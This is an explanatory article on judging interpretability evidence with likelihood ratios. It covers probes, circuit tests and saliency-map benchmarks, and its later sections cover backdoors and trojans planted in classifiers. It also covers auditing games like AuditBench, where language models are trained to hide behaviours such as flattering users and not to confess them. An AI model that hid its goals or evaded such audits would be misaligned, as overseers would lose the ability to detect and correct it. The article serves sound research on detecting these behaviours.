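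In the third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia with 160 million weights. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and were about 25 standard deviations ahead by the last layers. A small gain can be that many standard deviations when the random networks all score nearly the same, so this is strong evidence that training the layers added something, but not that it added much.

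A probe that beats guessing is little evidence of where the information came from. The sentiment result no longer supported a claim about what BERT had learned. The claim about parts of speech held only for the middle layers. The claim about places still held, but the embeddings accounted for most of the result.

### The same p-value with different ratios

A p-value is calculated from the null models alone, but a likelihood ratio also requires the probability of the result if the explanation is true, which can't be estimated from random networks, however many are used.

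Suppose a researcher will accept that a layer has learned about sentiment if its p-value is 5% or less. If layers that have learned about sentiment pass 80% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16 and a failure has a ratio of 0.21, so a failure is useful evidence that the layer hasn't learned about sentiment. If they pass only 10% of the time, because random networks do nearly as well, the ratios are 2 and 0.95, so a failure is almost no evidence.

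The sentiment experiment may be closer to the second case. Words such as "awful" already reveal a lot about a review, so a layer could have learned something beyond them and still not stand out. *Dead Salmons* does not estimate how often that would happen. Without that estimate, the result is a good reason to withdraw the original claim, but it gives little support to the opposite one.

A low p-value is evidence only against the null model, as with the randomisation tests for saliency maps, so it would not help the engineer choose between the tag, the scanner and the joint.

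### Tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned common claims about circuits into statistical tests. They set three strict requirements:

- equivalence: the circuit alone and the whole model outscore each other about equally often
- independence: with the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's score is unrelated to the whole model's score
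- minimality: removing any connection from the circuit usually matters more than removing one from a random path added to it

They tested six circuits. Two came from networks that other researchers had built by compiling a program into the weights, so the correct circuit was known. Both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained language models. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed the tests of independence and minimality. A circuit that predicts variable names in program documentation passed only minimality. The circuit for the sentences about Mary and John failed all three tests, as did the "greater-than" circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

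A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit meets the requirement, and the circuit passes unless the data show otherwise. With few examples, a bad circuit could easily pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests, and readers need that probability to judge how strongly a pass supports a circuit.

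Another test compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This makes luck an unlikely explanation for their faithfulness, but hardly anybody believes a random circuit is the mechanism.

A trimmed version of the published circuit is a more believable rival. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the Mary-and-John circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. High faithfulness is therefore little evidence for the published greater-than circuit over a version with half as many connections.

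The knockout results depended on what the researchers replaced the activations with. When they used activations from a similar sentence, knocking out either of these two circuits did more damage than knocking out the whole model. This did not happen when they used zeros. A large knockout effect is therefore weak evidence for a circuit until someone has checked it with another kind of replacement.

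### Hits and false alarms

Compiled networks are an example of planted ground truth. If researchers plant a flaw in some networks and leave it out of others, they can estimate how likely a tool is to flag each kind by counting. The tool's hit rate is the share of flawed networks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound networks it flags. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

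Suppose the engineer compares two tools on 20 knee networks that rely on the tag and 20 that do not. The heat map flags a network by marking the tag. The concept test flags a network when the network's answers seem to depend on activations associated with printed text.

| Tool | Flawed networks flagged | Sound networks flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
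| Concept test | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 | 0.53 |

The heat map flags more of the flawed networks than the concept test does. But if the probability of a flaw starts at 50%, a flag from the heat map raises it to only 57%, while a flag from the concept test raises it to 91%.

The absence of a flag is almost equally informative for both tools. It lowers the probability of a flaw to 33% for the heat map and 34% for the concept test, so neither result is enough to conclude that a network is sound. The concept test misses half the flawed networks. The heat map misses only a fifth, but it flags so many sound networks that the absence of a flag is little more reassuring.

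Twenty networks of each kind give only a rough estimate of the ratio. If the concept test's true false-alarm rate were 20%, it would raise at most one false alarm in 20 networks about 7% of the time, and its true ratio would be 2.5 instead of 10. With no false alarms, the ratio would appear infinite. A common correction adds one imaginary network to each outcome, which turns 0 of 20 into 1 of 22 and 10 of 20 into 11 of 22, for a ratio of 11. Claiming a ratio in the hundreds requires testing hundreds of sound networks.

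### Early benchmarks on image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several faults in image classifiers. In one test, they placed every bird in the training images against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned this shortcut and was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them. Maps from 15 saliency methods had similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98 with reference maps based on the background alone. But two of the methods scored below 0.1 against a simpler reference that marked the whole background equally.

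In a test of another fault, 10% of the training images were given the wrong label. The map for a mislabelled image was nearly the same whether the network had learned from the wrong label or the right one, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. The maps were therefore little help in finding labelling errors.

They also showed the maps and predictions to 54 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a classifier for sale. With gradient maps, the median was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both. People firmly rejected classifiers with most other faults, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

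The background test measured whether the maps found a shortcut that was there. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also measured how often maps pointed to one that was not. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. A network counted as flawed if adding the planted signal switched more than 85% of its answers to that class, and as sound if none of the signals switched as many as 10%. This table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical:

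| Method | Hand X-rays, flawed network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dog breeds, flawed network | Dog breeds, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

These figures are similarities, not probabilities, so their ratio is not a likelihood ratio. But on the dog photographs, the sound networks' maps marked the tag about as clearly as the flawed networks' maps, so a marked tag was poor evidence of a flaw. The maps distinguished sound from flawed networks somewhat better on the hand X-rays. On the blurred backgrounds, no method reliably revealed the flaw.

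Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate networks. People who did not know what flaw to look for did not clearly reject the flawed networks, whichever tool they used. Among people who did know, only those with TCAV rejected them. Their median rating was 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for people who had no explanations. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so somebody has to think of the hospital tag before TCAV can test for it.

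*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested a wider range of faults. It compared 24 unusual networks with 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in their random starting weights. A method detected an unusual network if that network's pictures were further, on average, from the normal networks' pictures than any normal network's were. If a thirteenth normal network behaved like the other 12, it would be wrongly flagged as unusual about one time in 13.

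Six of the networks had backdoors, which make a network misbehave when a trigger appears in the image. Caricatures, which are synthetic images showing what a layer responds to in a photograph, detected all six. With the 8% false-alarm rate, that gives a likelihood ratio of about 13. Integrated Gradients detected only one of the six, for a ratio of about 2. But it detected all four networks trained on images with the answer printed in the corner, while Caricatures detected one. A likelihood ratio measured on one kind of flaw may therefore be badly wrong for another.

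None of the five methods detected the three networks trained without one of the classes, or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces. A normal-looking picture was therefore no evidence that a network was free of these faults. The results also depended on how the researchers measured the distance between pictures. Guided backpropagation detected one of the six backdoors under one measure and five under another.

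Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their test easy. Real networks vary much more than the 12 normal ones in the test, and half the backdoors affected 30% to 50% of the training data. They therefore consider a failure strong evidence against a method, but a success only weak evidence for it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues also planted backdoors, which they call trojans. They measured how far the maps from 16 saliency methods differed from a mask of the trigger. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only one consistently beat a blank map.

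That result is less damning than it sounds, because a blank map is hard to beat on this measure. If the trigger covers 2% of the image, a blank map has an average error of only 0.02. A map that marks the whole trigger perfectly, but also gives every other pixel a faint score of 0.05, has an error of 0.049, even though a person could find the trigger at once on that map and never on the blank one. Comparing maps from networks with and without the trojan would be a better test of the maps' value as evidence.

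### Auditing games

Newer benchmarks plant behaviour in language models. In the auditing games that Karvonen and colleagues describe, researchers train a model to hide a behaviour, then measure how much a tool helps an auditor discover it.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and the other half from documents that describe it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

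The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target model to continue and didn't look inside the target model. Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Some tools produced accurate clues that the agent ignored or failed to distinguish from noise.

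All these figures are hit rates. With ten guesses, the agent can list a common behaviour such as flattery for almost any model. The 14 behaviours could serve as controls for one another. If the agent listed flattery for 80% of the flattering models and 40% of the others, its appearance on the list would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that results from model organisms, which are models with a planted behaviour, depend strongly on how researchers trained them. The paper also checks whether the behaviour leaks into ordinary conversations. On 1,000 general prompts per model, it appeared in at most 3.2% of responses, and in at most 1.0% for models trained directly on it. This check doesn't evaluate the interpretability tool, but it is necessary because a leak would make ordinary prompts useless as a control.

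### Easy targets, exploratory work and tuning

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow fine-tuning leaves recognisable traces in a model's activations (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, far above its overall rate.

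Flaws that are easy to detect inflate the hit rate. If the concept test flagged only 3 in 20 naturally flawed networks instead of 10, the likelihood ratio for a flag would drop from 10 to 3, and the ratio for no flag would rise from 0.53 to 0.89. Easy flaws do not distort the false-alarm rate, because it is measured on sound networks, but it can look too low if those networks are too alike.

Researchers can reduce the problem by planting the same behaviour in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking how natural a model's activations look before using it in a test. Researchers can also use behaviour that nobody planted and confirm its cause by experiment, as CHIVE does. Even an unrealistic benchmark can rule out a tool, since a tool that misses obvious planted flaws is unlikely to find subtle natural ones.

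*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory research, which is meant to produce hypotheses, from tests like these. The heat map that first drew attention to the hospital tag was useful even though it was weak evidence. The engineer made a mistake only if the report to the hospital presented the map as proof. The X-rays that suggested the hypothesis can't provide an independent test of it, so the test should use new ones.

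Finally, developers can tune a tool to a benchmark. One saliency method passed the randomisation test by producing nearly blank maps for random networks, which gave little evidence about its maps for trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models, covering 6 of the 14 behaviours, for adjusting their tools. But their main comparisons also include those six behaviours, so the results on the other eight are a fairer test. A stricter benchmark would also keep secret how the behaviours were planted, because a tool tuned on models that learned from documents may detect the documents rather than the behaviours.
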